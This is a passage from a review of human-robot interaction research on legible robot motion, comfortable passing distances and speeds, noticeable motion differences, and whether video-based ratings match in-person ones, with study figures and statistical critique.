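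Each participant worked with three kinds of motion, all of the same duration. Legible motion maximised the legibility score, predictable motion took the efficient path, and "functional" motion came from a planner that only avoids collisions. The researchers generated several functional paths and used the least legible one, so that condition shows how confusing such motion can be but is weak evidence of how confusing it usually is.

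In the most important trial, where the remaining cups stood close together, participants identified which cup the robot would take in 33 per cent less time with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. Legible motion made no difference when the cups stood far apart, because the efficient path was already clear enough. One man was almost as quick with the confusing functional motion, because he had noticed that the robot took the cups in the same order each round. Legible motion may therefore add little for people who know a robot's routine.

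Legible motion probably saved participants a modest amount of time on the whole order, although the difference from predictable motion was not statistically significant. Some participants identified the cup early but then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. Still, 15 of the 18 finished sooner with legible motion, which would be unlikely if it made no difference. The reported analysis seems to have treated the trials as if they came from separate people, so it could easily have missed a small saving that most participants shared.

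People did not feel safer when they could tell what the robot would do. They rated legible and predictable motion the same for safety and comfort, although 12 of the 18 preferred the legible motion overall. Even with the functional motion, their main complaint was that it was hard to coordinate with. Several people saw intentions in this motion. One thought the robot was searching before it chose a cup, and another said it had "tricked" them.

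Motion can also show what a robot has inferred about a person's goal. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that people steering an assistive arm with a joystick put in less effort when the arm's motion revealed which object the robot had inferred they wanted.

It is easy to tell what a robot is reaching for when the table is tidy and holds only a few cups. Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (*Through the Clutter*, 2024) had 40 people stand in front of real Baxter robots and guess which object the arm was reaching for. One table held five objects in a row, and the other held 20 bunched together. The arm paused partway, and participants ranked the five objects they thought most likely.

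The researchers compared two planners. The first had done best in the comparison by Wallkotter and colleagues, excluding the formula that relies on live guesses. It keeps the hand high until it is above the target, then lowers it. The second plans the path as if the target attracted the hand and every other object repelled it, so the path bends away from the other objects. The two did equally well on the tidy table. On the cluttered one, guesses were further from the target with both planners, but significantly closer with the second than with the first.

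Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues conclude that results from tidy tables don't carry over to cluttered ones. Their experiment shows that this can happen, but it used only one cluttered layout, and it changed the number of objects and the spacing between them together. Twenty objects would make the robot's target harder to guess even if they were evenly spread, so the experiment can't show how much of the difficulty came from crowding.

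### Does exaggerated motion look odd?

A common objection to legible motion is that it looks strange or wasteful, and the formula can indeed favour exaggerated paths. If the hand in the worked example moved ten units due right, the observer's probability for the right-hand cup would rise to 0.996, although the whole path would be 18 units long. The formula only compares the goals with each other, so a path that makes no sense for either cup can still give one of them a high probability. A person would more likely conclude that the robot had some other goal or had broken down.

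Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, tested a remedy that lets the planner exaggerate a motion only up to a set loss of predictability. Within that limit, people were better at telling what the robot's goal was. Beyond it, they found the motion confusing and became significantly less confident about the goal, so the objection is correct about large exaggerations.

Small ones do better, at least when people need the information. In the tea experiment, participants tended to rate the legible motion as *more* predictable than the efficient one. Some called the legible motion "direct" or "efficient", and some mistakenly said the efficient motion headed for the wrong cup at first. Dragan and colleagues call this rationalisation, meaning that people believed they would have expected whichever motion was easier to work with. Ratings of legibility and predictability correlated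 at 0.91, partly because the functional motion scored badly on both.

To check, the researchers asked 16 people online to imagine the motion they expected and then choose between videos of the two. These viewers didn't have to infer anything, and they picked the efficient motion about 70 per cent of the time. The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.025 suggests, because 11 out of 16 people would not be a significant majority, so the calculation probably counts more than one answer per person. But the result matches the direction the definitions predict. A rater who is told the goal before watching a clip will probably see an early curve as a detour, while one who has to work out the goal may find it natural.

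People also care how a robot exaggerates its motion. Many of those who watched the Baxter robots found sharp turns confusing and asked for smoother or straighter motion, and some disliked the hand hovering high above the table. Amirian and colleagues warn that their own method can make a robot zigzag, because it rewards the robot for steering away from every path that would suggest another goal.

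### Which side will it pass on?

A robot in a corridor hardly needs to exaggerate its motion to show its destination. The efficient path is also the most legible, since nobody would mistake the straight path to one end for a path to the other. But someone walking towards the robot mostly wants to know which side it will pass on, as Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) point out in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*.

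Forty-five people walked back and forth in a purpose-built hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long, sticking coloured labels on a pad at each end. On every crossing, a slim wheeled robot came towards them at up to 0.33 metres per second. Each person encountered five versions of its steering. One made its destination legible, another made no attempt to be legible, and a third signalled a randomly assigned passing side. The last two also signalled a side but adapted it to the person. One took the side the person seemed less likely to choose, and the other, called Social Momentum, reinforced whichever side was emerging from the movements of both the person and the robot.

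For each meeting, the researchers calculated how close the two would come if both kept their current speed and direction, and counted the conflict as settled once that distance rose above 0.8 metres and stayed there. The table gives the time between that moment and the closest approach, the robot's share of the avoidance, and people's ratings of its competence on a nine-point scale.

| What the robot made legible | Settled before closest approach | Robot's share of avoidance | Competence |
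|---|---|---|---|
| Passing side, Social Momentum | 1.63 s | 0.23 | 5.75 |
| Passing side, the one the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 s | 0.19 | 5.66 |
| Passing side, assigned at random | 1.22 s | 0.18 | 5.05 |
| Nothing | 0.28 s | 0.14 | 5.05 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 0.09 | 4.62 |

Making the destination legible did not help here. People found the destination-based robot less competent than the two adaptive ones and walked more abruptly around it. Some said it ignored where they were. All three robots that signalled a side settled the conflict about a second or more earlier than the others. The usual passing convention doesn't explain this, because the robot with a random side followed it in only 51 per cent of meetings, compared with 81 per cent for the destination-based robot.

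It is less clear that people understood the robot sooner. A robot that swerves early increases the predicted distance even if the person learns nothing from it, so the measure mixes communication with getting out of the way. When Goyal and colleagues asked people whether they could quickly tell where the robot wanted to go, the answers did not differ significantly between versions. The wording may partly explain this, since everyone knew the robot was going to the other end of the hallway and the question didn't mention sides.

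A second group of 45 people did the same task while listening to a spoken passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. They encountered only the two adaptive robots and the one that signalled nothing. Distraction slowed their walking from 1.11 to 0.96 metres per second and roughly doubled the mental effort they reported.

The observer formula can represent inattention by dividing every cost by a number λ (lambda) that grows with distraction. With a λ of 3, the probabilities in the cup example drop from 0.69 and 0.77 to 0.57 and 0.60, which are closer to chance, and the benefit of the exaggerated path shrinks from 0.07 to 0.03. Under this model, legible motion should help distracted people less. Goyal and colleagues expected the opposite, because distracted people would need more help.

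The experiment supported neither prediction. Conflicts still settled earlier with the adaptive robots, at 2.35 and 1.78 seconds before the closest approach, compared with 0.81 seconds for the robot that gave no signals. People also walked more smoothly around Social Momentum than around this robot. The researchers found no evidence that distraction changed the size of these benefits, but distracted walkers' ratings of the robots no longer differed significantly. The walkers may have responded to the robots' motion without noticing, or the robots may have done enough of the avoiding themselves. Conflicts settled even earlier with distracted people than with attentive ones. This would be odd if the measure reflected only people's understanding, so it gives some support to the second explanation.

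The distraction was also mild. Nine in ten participants answered every comprehension question correctly. The robot was slow, and a gong announced each crossing, a warning that someone reading a message in a real corridor would not get.

### Motion compared with lights and words

A robot can also signal its next move. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people clips online of the four-legged robot Spot at a crosswalk, turning, passing a pedestrian or starting to move. Within each situation, Spot followed the same path but gave different signals. Viewers predicted what it would do next by choosing from six answers.

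With no signal, about 14 per cent of viewers chose correctly, roughly what random guessing would produce. This rose to 44 per cent with body movements such as leaning into a turn or crouching to yield, 58 with lights, 82 with a spoken announcement and 88 with a text display. Adding a second signal to the explicit ones did not increase accuracy. The text result is unsurprising, since a display reading "TURNING LEFT" comes close to giving the viewer the answer. The videos also enlarged the display, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that online clips may overstate how well explicit signals work in person.

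People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Without any signal, their confidence averaged about 4.7 on a seven-point scale, although they guessed no better than chance. With body movements, they were right three times as often, but their confidence was lower, at about 4.2. A researcher who only asks people whether the motion was clear could therefore rank the signals incorrectly. The body movements were postures and gestures added to a fixed path, so the study does not show how well people read an exaggerated path.

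### From the video to the corridor

A correct guess from a video shows that the motion contained enough information for someone who was looking for it. The viewer knows that a question is coming, and the answer choices on the screen limit the goals she has to consider. The clip starts when the motion starts, and the camera points at the robot. She can give the whole clip her attention, and a wrong answer has no consequences for her.

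A distracted person walking past has none of this help. She may look up too late to see the revealing early part of the motion, which the legibility formula weights most. The robot may be outside her field of view, which Amirian and colleagues account for by leaving unseen parts of the path out of their score. She may also be considering the wrong possibilities for what the robot will do, or none. And she has to act on her guess while walking. Even the attentive tea makers sometimes stopped to check when they already knew the right cup.

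A test that asks for a spoken or written guess could also miss what people pick up, as it would if the distracted walkers in the hallway adjusted to the robot without being aware of it. Neither the video studies nor the hallway study tested the same motions on both viewers and distracted walkers, so the size of the difference between the two groups is unknown. The share of correct guesses from a video is best treated as a measure of how readable the motion is under good conditions. To find out whether passers-by read the motion in time, researchers have to watch what they do when the robot comes towards them.

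## Which motions are comfortable, and which differences do people notice?

People may dislike how a robot passes them even when they can tell which side it will take. It may come too close, go too fast or brake in a way that looks hesitant. Researchers have varied distance, speed and smoothness to measure how each affects comfort, and some changes affect people's ratings far more than others do.

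### Passing distance

Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*, had 32 people walk down a corridor while the humanoid robot Pepper drove past them at 0.35 metres per second. The passing distance, measured between the centres of the robot and the person, ranged from 50 to 130 centimetres. After each pass, people rated their comfort from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.12 at 50 centimetres and peaked at 6.65 at 110 centimetres. Each extra 10 centimetres raised the ratings significantly up to 90 centimetres, but further increases made no significant difference.

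The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings:

comfort = 1 + a (1 − exp(−d²/2σ²))

Here d is the distance in centimetres, a (5.71 in this experiment) is how far comfort can rise above the lowest rating, and σ is larger for people who need more room. The curve rises steeply at first and levels off at about 6.7.

The value of σ depended on the order of the passes. In the first half of the experiment the robot passed a little farther away each time, and σ was about 34. In the second half it passed a little closer each time, and σ was about 44. The curve therefore gives a pass at 50 centimetres a comfort of 4.8 in the first half and 3.7 in the second. Neggers and colleagues think people compared each pass with the one before. Everyone went through the passes in the same order, so fatigue or boredom may also have lowered the later ratings.

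If a rating of 6 is comfortable enough, a threshold the researchers admit is arbitrary, the robot should pass at about 80 centimetres. That leaves a gap of about 36 centimetres between robot and person, so a preferred distance is hard to interpret without knowing where it was measured from. Other studies report similar figures. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026) says that Pacchierotti and colleagues tested 20, 30 and 40 centimetres and found 40 the most comfortable. In its own hallway trials, comfort rose sharply at around half a metre and then levelled off.

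A wider detour is not always better. Goyal and colleagues note that very wide detours looked inefficient in Pacchierotti's work. Such detours may also be impossible in a narrow corridor.

### Passing speed

In a second experiment by Neggers and colleagues, a wheeled industrial robot 1.21 metres tall passed or overtook 21 people at speeds from 0.35 to 1.7 metres per second. People were generally less comfortable the faster it went. But when the robot passed more than 80 centimetres away, they preferred 0.8 metres per second to 0.35. They often had to wait for the slow robot to finish its run, and they knew from other trials that it could go faster. *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation*, a review of robot navigation among people, cites several experiments in which passing both too slowly and too fast caused discomfort.

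People disliked being overtaken by the robot, rating it 4.55 on average, compared with 5.51 when the robot came towards them. Part of this difference is due to speed, because the robot overtook people only at the two highest speeds, but overtaking also scored lower at the same speed. A likely reason is that people can't see a robot behind them and have to guess from its sound where it is going.

People also keep farther away from faster robots. *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots* reports that in real crowds, the smallest gap between pedestrians and a robot grew by about 0.4 metres for each extra metre per second of robot speed, or 0.2 metres in dense crowds. The speed of other pedestrians made much less difference, at 0.03 to 0.11 metres. *The Influence of Demographic Variation on the Perception of Industrial Robot Movements* (2024) cites an experiment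 with 30 people in which preferred distances also increased with speed, while age and gender had no effect.

Jafari and colleagues tested much higher speeds. A robot came towards 32 people in a hallway at either 1.4 metres per second, a normal walking pace, or 2.8, a jog. Average comfort was 4.04 out of 5 at the lower speed and 3.56 at the higher one. Of the six features they examined, comfort was most closely related to the shortest projected time to collision, which is how soon the two would collide if neither changed course. This measure combines distance with closing speed. *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) likewise found that minimum distance was not the dominant influence on comfort.

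Even together, the six features predicted comfort poorly. A formula combining them correctly classified people as comfortable or uncomfortable in 66 per cent of trials. People were comfortable in 95 of the 145 trials, so predicting "comfortable" every time would have been right almost as often, but would have missed all 50 uncomfortable trials. The formula identified 32 of them, though that figure is probably too favourable because the researchers tuned the formula on the same trials they tested it on.

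Some of the remaining variation comes from the robot and the setting. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, ran the same experiment in Michigan and Toulouse with 80 people in total. Pairs of participants built block towers in a square workspace 3.5 metres wide while a robot drove among them at up to 0.3 metres per second. The Michigan robot was slim and weighed 24.5 kilograms, while the Toulouse robot weighed 227 kilograms.

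People reported more discomfort in Michigan, near the smaller robot. Faster and more direct robot motion was associated with greater discomfort only in Toulouse. The researchers suspect that people in Michigan tended to ignore the small robot and reach around it, so it got stuck next to the tables they needed. The researchers can't separate the effect of the robot from differences between the participants.

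### Speeding up or slowing down near a person

Slowing down near people makes a robot safer but may also make it look less sure of itself. In *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction*, 111 people with an average age of 25 interacted with a robot arm picking up and placing objects. When a person got in its way, the arm moved around them, either speeding up or slowing down and keeping either a short or a long distance. Everyone experienced all four combinations and, after each one, rated their workload and described the robot on ten adjective pairs, using a four-point scale.

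The table shows average ratings. Higher numbers mean that the robot seemed more hesitant, weaker or rougher, or that the task was more demanding.

| Rating | Slows down, short distance | Slows down, long distance | Speeds up, short distance | Speeds up, long distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant rather than confident | 2.55 | 2.52 | 2.25 | 2.23 |
| Weak rather than strong | 2.03 | 2.13 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
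| Rough rather than smooth | 2.39 | 2.39 | 2.31 | 2.26 |
| Workload | 2.56 | 2.44 | 2.50 | 2.38 |

The arm looked more hesitant and weaker when it slowed down, with good evidence for both effects (p ≤ 0.001). The difference in hesitancy was about a third of the standard deviation, so many people must have seen little or no difference. Slowing down also made the arm look rougher (p = 0.037) and more fragile (p = 0.029), but these results are less certain because testing three effects for each of ten adjective pairs should produce one or two p-values below 0.05 by chance alone.

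Distance had no strong effect on any of the adjective ratings. People rated the arm as slightly more polite when it kept farther away, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.08). Workload didn't differ significantly either, but it was low throughout, so a better motion could have reduced it only slightly.

The researchers conclude that the timing of a motion matters more than clearance for how acceptable a robot seems. This may be true of the motions they compared, but they don't report the distances or speeds in numbers. If the short and long distances differed by only a few centimetres, it's no surprise that they made little difference. None of the adjective pairs covered comfort or safety, and people may well find a robot confident and strong but still prefer it not to speed up beside their hands.

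In the cup-clearing study by Schulz and colleagues, 38 participants worked with a robot in a furnished house and rated how safe, likeable, intelligent, lifelike and human-like it seemed. None of these ratings differed significantly between constant acceleration and easing in and out of each movement, which animators call "slow in, slow out". The researchers didn't want to draw attention to the robot's motion, so participants thought the study was about how it handled the handover.

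The two motions also differed less than the researchers had intended. Momentum smoothed out the constant acceleration, and the robot turned the same way in both versions. A fault added a more obvious difference. The robot registered itself as stuck and turned on the spot in 17 of the 76 rounds with eased motion, compared with 4 of the 76 with constant acceleration. Many participants mentioned this turning in their questionnaires, and it may explain why participants rated the eased version as less predictable (3.70 against 3.96 out of 5).

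In a pilot study that Schulz, Holthaus and colleagues describe in *Humans’ Perception of a Robot Moving*, participants noticed the difference between the two profiles, especially when the robot stopped. The people clearing away cups may have been too busy to notice it, or they may have noticed and not cared.

The arm study made a larger change at a more important moment. It varied whether the robot sped up or slowed down just as it was avoiding someone, while both robots in the house sped up and slowed down at the same points. It also had almost three times as many participants and asked directly whether the robot seemed confident. Smoother driving also made little difference to comfort in the experiment by Stratton and colleagues. One version of their robot accelerated significantly less than another, and a participant called it "a lot smoother", but the two caused similar discomfort.

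### Moving aside early

*Look Further* (Shiba, Obata and colleagues, 2026) studied how early a delivery robot should react to an oncoming person. The robot, built for apartment buildings in Toyota Woven City, is 65 centimetres wide and travels at 0.4 metres per second. In a pilot study with ten people, it moved aside so abruptly at 2 or 4 metres that it seemed less safe. Participants still found 6 metres uncomfortably close, and 10 metres confused some of them. The researchers chose 8 metres, which leaves four or five seconds before the robot and a person walking at a normal pace meet.

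In the main study, 42 employees of the company walked through a mock-up hallway. The researchers excluded one who deliberately provoked the robot. In the frontal approach, the robot either moved from the middle to the left at 8 metres or was already driving on the left when the person appeared. When it was already on the left, it kept its speed, slowed down at 1.2 metres or stopped at 1.2 metres.

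On seven-point scales, the early move scored 5.15 for safety and 5.49 for smoothness, significantly higher than keeping speed, slowing down or stopping. It scored 5.43 for politeness, which was significantly higher than keeping speed or slowing down, but not significantly higher than stopping. People didn't get through the hallway any faster, although some thought they did. Several said they felt safer because they could see that the robot had noticed them.

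The early move may not fully explain the better ratings. The robot that moved aside also ended up 20 centimetres closer to the wall than the others, which gave people more room to pass. In the corridor study by Neggers and colleagues, an extra 20 centimetres raised comfort noticeably at close range. The smoothness score also covered more than how evenly the robot moved, since its items included whether the robot took people into account and whether it disturbed them.

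At a blind corner, the robot couldn't detect people from far away, and moving aside brought no significant benefit. Many participants said in interviews that they barely noticed a difference between the robot's behaviours. One hadn't noticed it stopping or slowing down, and only understood what it had done after seeing a diagram of the tasks. The robot was moving at only 0.4 metres per second, so braking changed little.

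Participants who did notice differences disagreed about which behaviour was best. Some wanted the robot to show that it had seen them, while others wanted it to carry on naturally and let them make way. Because preferences were so divided, similar average scores don't show that people were indifferent.

### How large must a difference be?

If people give two motions the same comfort rating, they may not have noticed a difference, or they may have noticed one and not minded. For example, people walking past the robot Pepper at more than 90 centimetres might still notice another 10 centimetres of distance without feeling more comfortable. To find out which explanation is right, researchers can measure the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change that people reliably detect. They show people pairs of motions that differ in only one feature and reduce the difference until people can no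 longer tell the motions apart.

Von Zitzewitz, Boesch and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the Human Likeness of a Humanoid Robot*, applied this method to videos of a small humanoid robot making a grasping movement. They varied its speed and the order in which its joints started to move, and defined the threshold for each as the smallest difference that at least 90 per cent of viewers noticed. They then changed each feature in multiples of its threshold. Changing the joint order had a greater effect on how human-like the robot seemed than changing the speed.

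Few other studies have measured such thresholds for robot motion, and there seem to be none for clearance or jerk. The method does work for other properties of robots. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), people compared settings for how much control an assistive robot took, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most could detect a difference of 0.2, but most said settings 0.1 apart were equal.

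*Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* (Zaal, Bongers and colleagues, 2012) reviews earlier experiments in which people watched dots move across a screen. They noticed acceleration once the speed had changed by about 20 to 25 per cent of its average. By that measure, a robot driving at 0.8 metres per second would have to reach about 1 metre per second before people noticed it speeding up. This is only a rough guide, because Zaal and colleagues found that people don't judge acceleration by this ratio, and a robot coming straight towards someone looks different from a dot crossing a screen.

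What people notice also depends on the robot and on whether they know what to look for. In *A Joint Motion Model for Human-Like Robot-Human Handover* (2018), two-thirds of participants saw no difference between two ways of moving a humanoid's arm, but the difference was much clearer to them on an industrial arm. In a second phase, when they knew what to look for, 93 per cent had an opinion on which humanoid motion was more human-like.

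Small differences may affect comfort even if nobody is aware of them. In the second experiment by Neggers and colleagues, the robot drifted about 15 centimetres to its left on each run, which the researchers noticed only afterwards. When the robot came towards people, it passed about 3 centimetres closer on the side it drifted to than on the other, and comfort was 0.23 points lower. When it overtook them, it passed about 14 centimetres closer on that side, and comfort was 0.68 points lower. Dutch traffic habits could explain why people preferred to be overtaken on the left, but not why they were less comfortable when an oncoming robot passed on their left. The drift would explain both, although the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

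### What this means for jerk

Engineers often plan motions to minimise jerk, partly because low jerk is thought to look smooth. But a large difference in jerk can make very little difference to what people see. Suppose two robots speed up from rest to 1 metre per second in two seconds, one at a constant rate and the other along a cosine curve, which makes the start and finish gentler. In theory, the first has infinite jerk when its acceleration starts and stops, while the second never exceeds about 1.2 metres per second cubed. If they started side by side, neither would ever be more than 7 centimetres ahead, and their speeds would never differ by more than 0.11 metres per second.

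A planner can also reduce jerk by slowing the robot down. If the same motion takes 10 per cent longer, its average speed falls by 9 per cent, but its total squared jerk, which planners often minimise, falls by 38 per cent. Without a measured threshold, nobody can say whether a person would notice the change, so a large fall in squared jerk is not evidence that a motion looks smoother or feels more comfortable.

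People may prefer motion with some jerk to motion with the least possible jerk. *Gesticulator* (2020) compared computer-generated gestures of an animated figure. Among gestures with less jerk than a real person's, viewers preferred those closer to the human level, but too much jerk looked unnatural. If the same holds for robots, an engineer should aim for a range of jerk instead of the minimum.

Limiting jerk is still worthwhile because jerk can shake a robot's joints or spill the coffee it is carrying, whether or not anyone is watching. People may also be better at feeling differences in motion than at seeing them. Mignone, Parziale and colleagues (2023), in *Observation vs. interaction in the recognition of human-like movements*, asked 36 people whether drawing movements came from a human or a machine. They were right only about half the time when they watched animations. But when they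 held the tip of a robot arm as it drew, with their eyes and ears covered, 28 of the 36 correctly identified movements at constant speed as artificial.

Some of this success came from people tending to call anything the robot did artificial, since 17 of the 36 also called the recorded human movements artificial. But the gap between 28 and 17 suggests that people could feel a difference they hadn't been able to see. The comparison between feeling and seeing isn't quite even, because people felt three drawings before each answer and watched only one. Still, the result suggests that the speed profile may matter more for a robot that guides someone's hand than for one that drives past in a corridor.

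## Do ratings of a video match ratings given in person?

In 2006, Woods, Walters and colleagues at the University of Hertfordshire had 15 people watch a robot approach them, once in the room and once on a screen, and answer the same questions about both (*Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods*). The team then repeated the comparison with 42 people in a rented flat, where a wheeled robot brought each participant a snack.

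The larger study had four scenarios. The participant sat or stood in the middle of the living room, sat at a table, or stood against a wall, and the robot approached from several directions. Each person took part in two scenarios, both live and on video, and each scenario had 21 participants. Half of the people in the study saw the video first. They rated each direction from 1 to 5 for comfort and efficiency.

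Comfort ratings did not differ significantly between live and video. In both, people at the table most disliked approaches from behind, and people against the wall most disliked a robot coming straight at them. The results differed only for efficiency at the table. On video, people rated approaches from the front as more efficient than approaches from behind, but in person they showed no significant preference.

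### Order, size and level

Video ratings can match in-person ratings in their order, in the differences between them or in their absolute level. Suppose people rate a robot's motion 6, 5 and 3 out of 7 when it passes them at a wide, medium and close distance. If people watching a video give ratings of 5, 4 and 2, the order and differences match, but every rating is one point too low. If they give 5, 4.7 and 4.2, only the order matches.

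How closely video ratings must match in-person ratings depends on their purpose. An engineer who wants the more comfortable of two motions only needs the order to match. To decide whether the extra comfort is worth a slower delivery, she also needs the size of the difference to match. To set a minimum passing distance, she needs the ratings themselves to match, because she has to know at what distance a pass stops being acceptable.

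In the wall scenario, approaches from the front were rated least comfortable and those from the front right most comfortable, both live and on video. The average comfort ratings were 3.33 live and 3.62 on video for the front, 4.05 and 4.14 for the front left, and 4.19 and 4.29 for the front right. The difference between the best and worst directions was 0.86 points live and 0.67 on video. Video ratings were slightly higher for all three directions, but live ratings tended to be slightly higher in the pilot with 15 people, so there is no sign of a consistent shift between the two.

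### What 21 people can show

Finding no significant difference between live and video ratings doesn't show that they are equivalent. Suppose the difference between a person's live and video ratings has a standard deviation of 1 point. With 21 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average difference then extends about 0.46 points either way. That is more than half the 0.86-point gap between the best and worst directions, so video could shift ratings considerably without the test detecting it.

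To show equivalence, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. If the limit were a quarter of a point, they would need at least 64 people with the same spread of ratings.

The disagreement about efficiency also needs caution, because a preference that is significant on video but not live doesn't establish that the two differ. When the researchers compared live and video ratings directly, they found a significant difference for one of the five directions, the approach from the rear right, which people rated as more efficient live (p = 0.03). Five independent tests have a 23 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result even if nothing differs. If the disagreement is real, the camera angle may explain it, since the clips began with an outside view of the robot's route, which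 someone sitting with their back to the robot could not see.

For the final approach, the clips switched to the view of the person the robot was approaching, so the similar comfort ratings may not hold for videos filmed entirely from above or from the side. The ratings may also have been more alike because people who had just rated an approach in person or on video could remember their answer when they rated the other version.

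Average ratings from live and video sessions can match even when individuals give different answers. In the pilot, 85 per cent of participants named the same least liked direction live and on video, but only about 58 per cent named the same favourite. Most of those who changed their favourite switched between left and right, and had no strong preference between the two. To tell how much of the switching was due to the video, one would need to know how often people name the same favourite after two live sessions.

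The participants in the pilot also judged whether the robot stopped too close, too far away or about right. Their live and video answers agreed in 60 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the direction of approach. When they judged its speed, 13 of the 15 (87 per cent) gave the same answer both times, compared with about 47 per cent expected by chance. But the robot always approached at 0.4 metres per second and slowed to 0.25 near the person, so this agreement doesn't show that people could tell a faster approach from a slower one on video.

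### Do people respond less strongly to a video?

In *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* (Tashiro, Yonezawa and Yamazoe, 2025), ten people watched a small robot arm move a board-game piece, both live and on video. The arm followed the same path in all seven versions of the motion. One version was slow with long pauses, and each of the others had either a faster movement or a shorter pause in one phase. Participants used parts of the Godspeed questionnaire to rate how human-like, lifelike and intelligent the arm seemed. They also rated how confident, hesitant and hurried it seemed, and whether it seemed to want the opponent to capture the piece.

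In person, people rated the arm as significantly more lifelike when it withdrew quickly and more intelligent when it paused longer before lifting the piece. On video, none of the Godspeed ratings differed significantly between versions, and the only significant effect was that the arm seemed more willing to lose the piece when it withdrew quickly. Tashiro and colleagues conclude that people respond more strongly to motion when the robot is physically present.

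The evidence that effects are smaller on video than in person is weak. Six versions and seven ratings make 42 comparisons in each medium, of which about two should have a p-value below 0.05 by chance alone. Two in-person comparisons and one video comparison fell below that threshold. Showing a real difference would require testing the in-person effects against the video effects directly, instead of comparing which ones reached significance. None of the ratings concerned comfort or safety.

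### What the meta-analyses averaged

Combining small studies can make up for the few participants in each. *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, combines 34 studies that compared a physically present robot with a similar one on a screen or in virtual reality. It reports no significant difference in how human-like the robot seemed, how much people experienced it as a real social partner (social presence) or how engaged they were.

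The table gives the results after the researchers removed outliers. The correlation measures how strongly the outcome depended on whether the robot was physically present. Heterogeneity is the share of the variation between studies that is not due to chance.

| Outcome | Studies | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval | Heterogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 11 | −0.01 | −0.18 to 0.15 | 64% |
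| Social presence | 9 | −0.12 | −0.41 to 0.16 | 79% |
| Engagement | 9 | −0.19 | −0.41 to 0.04 | 75% |

These intervals are too wide to establish equivalence. With groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.41 corresponds to a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, which most researchers would call large. The studies' results also varied widely, so an average near zero may combine studies in which physical presence mattered a good deal with others in which it didn't. Esterwood and colleagues recommend that researchers now study when the differences arise instead of whether they exist.

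The analysis also doesn't cover how people feel about a robot's motion. Esterwood and colleagues sorted outcomes into 16 groups but pooled only three, none of which covered perceived safety or comfort with motion. They also excluded studies without direct interaction, which probably rules out many encounters where a robot only drives past. A person watching a video and a person in the corridor can find a robot equally human-like but disagree about whether it passed too close.

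A preprint on acceptance, *Physically Present or Virtually Represented*, comes a little closer. It pools eight aspects of acceptance, including attitude, trust, social presence, intention to use, enjoyment, anxiety and actual use, across 30 studies with 1,944 participants. The overall correlation was 0.07 (confidence interval −0.02 to 0.16), which makes a large average effect unlikely. Heterogeneity was again moderate to high, and neither display type nor measurement type explained it. Anxiety is related to perceived safety, but someone can be relaxed about a robot in general and still dislike one of its movements. An earlier analysis of mostly assistive robots, *A Meta-Analysis on Remote HRI and In-Person HRI*, grouped its outcomes into positive experience, perceptions and attitudes, and efficacy, so it has no separate result for comfort with motion either.

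These results seem to contradict Jamy Li's 2015 review, *The benefit of being physically present*, which favoured physical robots. Esterwood and colleagues say that review was qualitative and did not analyse the statistical data directly. It also included comparisons between physical robots and virtual characters, which may differ in design as well as physical presence. Esterwood and colleagues excluded studies in which the two robots differed drastically.

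The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because the confidence intervals are wide enough to include the kind of advantage Li described. Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers measure. Esterwood and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues, which found an advantage for physical robots in objective measures but not in what people reported. Esterwood and colleagues found no such advantage for objectively measured engagement, but their analysis included only five studies, and the confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.26.

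### Robots, signals and a closed door

When the differences are large, video and in-person ratings often follow the same order. In *Investigating the Validity of Online Robot Evaluations* (Babel, Asenbauer and colleagues, 2021), 29 people rated three service robots online and then in a laboratory. The differences between the robots were similar in both settings for trust, fear, humanness and uncanniness, but not for reliability or for whether people intended to use them. Comparing different robots is an easier test than comparing two motions of one robot, because much of what makes a robot look frightening is visible in a picture. The online session always came first, so participants may also have remembered their earlier ratings.

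In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand a robot's signals equally well online and in person. They showed video clips of the signals to 97 people online and the same signals live to 139 visitors at a science museum in Munich. The wheeled robot signalled things such as a turn, a request for attention or a fault, using either coloured lights or a small humanoid mounted on top, which spoke and gestured. People chose each signal's meaning from six answers.

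The average share of correct answers was 0.65 online and 0.35 in the museum. Speech and gestures scored higher than lights overall (0.55 against 0.42), and their scores fell less in the museum. The online test therefore showed which kind of signal worked better, but it greatly overestimated how well people would understand the signals in the museum and underestimated the advantage of speech and gestures there.

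The drop may have causes other than the robot's physical presence. Museum visitors watched in groups of 5 to 30, some from poor angles, and couldn't replay a signal as the online viewers could. The visitors and online viewers were also different people. But passers-by in a real building can't replay a signal either, so online scores of this kind are likely to be too high for such places. The study tested lights, gestures and speech, so its results may not apply to legible paths.

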